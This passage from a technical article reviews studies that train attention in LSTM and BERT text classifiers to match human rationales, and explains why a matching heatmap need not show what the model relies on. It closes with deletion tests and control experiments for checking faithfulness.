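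| Measure | LSTM | LSTM trained on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 (five models voting) | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| Average rationale rank | 1.73 | 0.86 |
| Tweets where a marked word mattered most | 50% | 69% |
| Tweets that became "aggression" after adding "on", out of 800 | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| The same after adding "into" | 26.9 | 10.3 |

Rationale rank is the number of words that influence the prediction more than the most influential marked word does, so 0 is best. The researchers measured influence by masking words instead of using attention weights, so their results are better evidence than a heatmap would be. Training on the marks changed which words the LSTM relied on, and the LSTM became less sensitive to all six neutral words that the researchers inserted.

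Even after the improvement, an unmarked word was the most influential one in about 31% of the tweets, and the older convolutional model changed its prediction less often for two of the six words. The experts also pointed out that lists of words couldn't express their reasoning, which often depended on who was talking to whom, so a model can learn to rely on the marked words without capturing why they were aggressive.

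### Sparse weights, heuristics and human marks

Expert marks are expensive, so Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared them with two cheaper options. They trained BiLSTMs on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, posts from HateXplain and Yelp reviews, adding one of three terms to the loss:

- **Regularisation** penalises the entropy of the weights, which pushes attention onto fewer words without saying which.
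- **Semi-supervision** uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a target that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives.
- **Supervision** uses the human marks. Training the softmax weights on them directly failed, so the researchers passed the raw attention scores through a sigmoid and compared the result with the marks by a measure of overlap.

They scored plausibility by AUPRC against the human marks. Regularisation and supervision both improved it on all three datasets, but regularisation was hard to tune. With a strong penalty on the sentence pairs, F1 fell from 0.815 to about 0.793, and a published example had only one highlighted word left in each sentence ("with" and "rug"). Supervision also reduced accuracy somewhat on those pairs. A model has to compare the words that the two sentences share to do the task, but annotators were told not to highlight them, and Nguyen and colleagues blame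 the loss of accuracy on that instruction.

Semi-supervision worked on Yelp and e-SNLI but did little on HateXplain, where the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. As the researchers strengthened the semi-supervision term, the agreement between attention and human marks settled at the heuristic target's own score, 0.65 on Yelp and 0.52 on HateXplain. The attention reproduced the heuristic and was therefore about as plausible as the heuristic. For these two datasets, the heuristic also weighted words by how often annotators had marked them, so it was not independent of the marks used for scoring.

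Adding BiLSTM layers lowered plausibility under all three methods. With three or five layers, the states presumably hold so much context that the attention layer can't easily distinguish between words. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether the models relied on the highlighted words, so their study provides evidence on how to make heatmaps plausible but not on whether they are faithful.

### Why a match after training proves little

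Suppose reviews end with a rating such as "8/10", while experts mark words such as "superb". The right-to-left half of a BiLSTM reads the rating first and can carry it into every hidden state. The prediction is then the same wherever the attention weights fall, so the weights don't affect the label loss, and only the divergence term determines them. Training moves nearly all the attention to "superb", and the heatmap matches the experts' marks almost perfectly even though the model still predicts from the rating.

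The loss penalizes wrong labels and misplaced attention weights, but it doesn't require any connection between the labels and the weights. The more a BiLSTM has mixed its inputs, the more easily it can get both right independently.

Results on HateXplain suggest that something like this happens in practice. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* lists scores for a bidirectional recurrent model with attention, trained with and without the human rationales:

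| Measure | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.614 | 0.629 |
| Attention's agreement with rationales (token F1) | 0.369 | 0.506 |
| LIME's agreement with rationales (token F1) | 0.386 | 0.407 |
| Comprehensiveness of attention (higher is better) | 0.278 | 0.281 |
| Sufficiency of attention (lower is better) | −0.001 | 0.039 |

LIME uses only the model's predictions, not its attention weights. Attention moved 0.137 closer to the human rationales, but LIME's explanations moved only 0.021 closer. Deleting the most attended words lowered the predicted probability by about as much as before. Training therefore seems to have changed the heatmap much more than it changed what the model used. LIME is an imperfect measure, and the scores have no error bars, but the result clearly differs from that of the tweet study, where masking words showed that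 the same kind of training had produced a large change in the model itself.

The main experiments in that 2025 work use BERT, a Transformer. The method, Supervised Rational Attention, trains a single attention head by penalising the squared difference between the head's weights and the human marks. As the researchers raised the penalty strength from 0 to 100, agreement with the marks (token F1) rose from 0.122 to 0.678, while label F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69.

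Training any of the 12 heads in the same layer gave an agreement of about 0.65. If any head can learn to match the rationale with almost no effect on the predictions, its attention evidently needs little connection with how the model decides. BERT can still use the rest of the post through its many other heads. The paper describes the resulting explanations as more faithful, but its figures are mixed. Compared with ordinary BERT attention, sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, while comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417.

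In one of its published examples, annotators had labelled as hate speech a post that compared refugees to rabid animals. The trained head highlighted the words they had marked, but the model gave "offensive" a probability of 60% and "hate speech" 39%. A user who saw only the heatmap would think the model had classified the post correctly.

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) reports a related problem with convolutional networks. For 166 film reviews that both models classified correctly, crowd workers preferred the sentences selected by the model trained on human rationales 43% of the time and those selected by ordinary attention 20% of the time. On reviews that both models got wrong, the rationale-trained model tended to select sentences that supported the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often selected sentences that supported the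 right one. There were too few of these cases to be sure. If the pattern holds, training on rationales makes mistakes more convincing, though the selected sentences may also show more accurately what led to them.

### Showing the predictor only the selected words

A stricter design lets the prediction use only selected text. Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who had taken opposing sides in the dispute about attention, proposed it in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). One model scores the words by attention or gradients, and a simple rule uses the scores to select a snippet. A separately trained second model then predicts the label from the snippet alone. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first model, because that model doesn't make the final prediction.

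In the film review example, the second model could use "8/10" only if the snippet contained it. If the snippet matches the expert marks, that is therefore good evidence that the second model had access to the marked words and not to most of the others. The snippet doesn't show which of its words mattered, or why the first model chose it. The first model's choice of snippet can also carry information about the label, like the punctuation code imagined earlier for the small word-by-word network. Expert marks would expose such a code here too, as long as nobody had trained the first model on them.

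### Checks that still work after training on marks

Agreement on sequences outside the training set is worth reporting because it shows whether the attention layer has learned to recognise the kind of evidence experts mark. A hospital could use such a model to find passages for a coder to review. But this agreement can't show that the model's prediction depends on those passages. In the film review example, the model would highlight "superb" in new reviews too.

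A check that holds out a whole type of evidence is harder to pass. A developer could train the attention only on marked diagnoses, then check it on records where a blood test was decisive. If the attention moves to the blood result, the model didn't learn this from marks on similar inputs. This check still measures only the attention weights, so a deletion test is needed as well.

For the deletion test, the developer should train two models that differ only in the attention loss, and delete the same marked words from the same held-out texts in both. The test has to delete the words themselves, not just their attention weights. Suppose deleting the marked words lowers the predicted probability by 0.20 in the ordinary model and 0.55 in the one trained with the attention loss, while deleting random words lowers it by 0.05 in each. Training with the attention loss has then made the model rely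 more on the experts' evidence. If the drops are instead 0.20 and 0.21 while the lift rises from 1.5 to 8, the heatmap has improved but the model relies on that evidence about as much as before.

As a control, the developer trains a third model with the same $\lambda$ on deliberately wrong marks, so that it attends to neutral words such as the second noun in each text. If it reaches the same accuracy and an equally high lift on those nouns, then this kind of model can learn to highlight almost anything without changing its predictions, and agreement with the real marks is no more trustworthy than agreement with the wrong ones. If accuracy falls sharply, the weights constrain what the model can use, and the deletion test is more likely to confirm the match.
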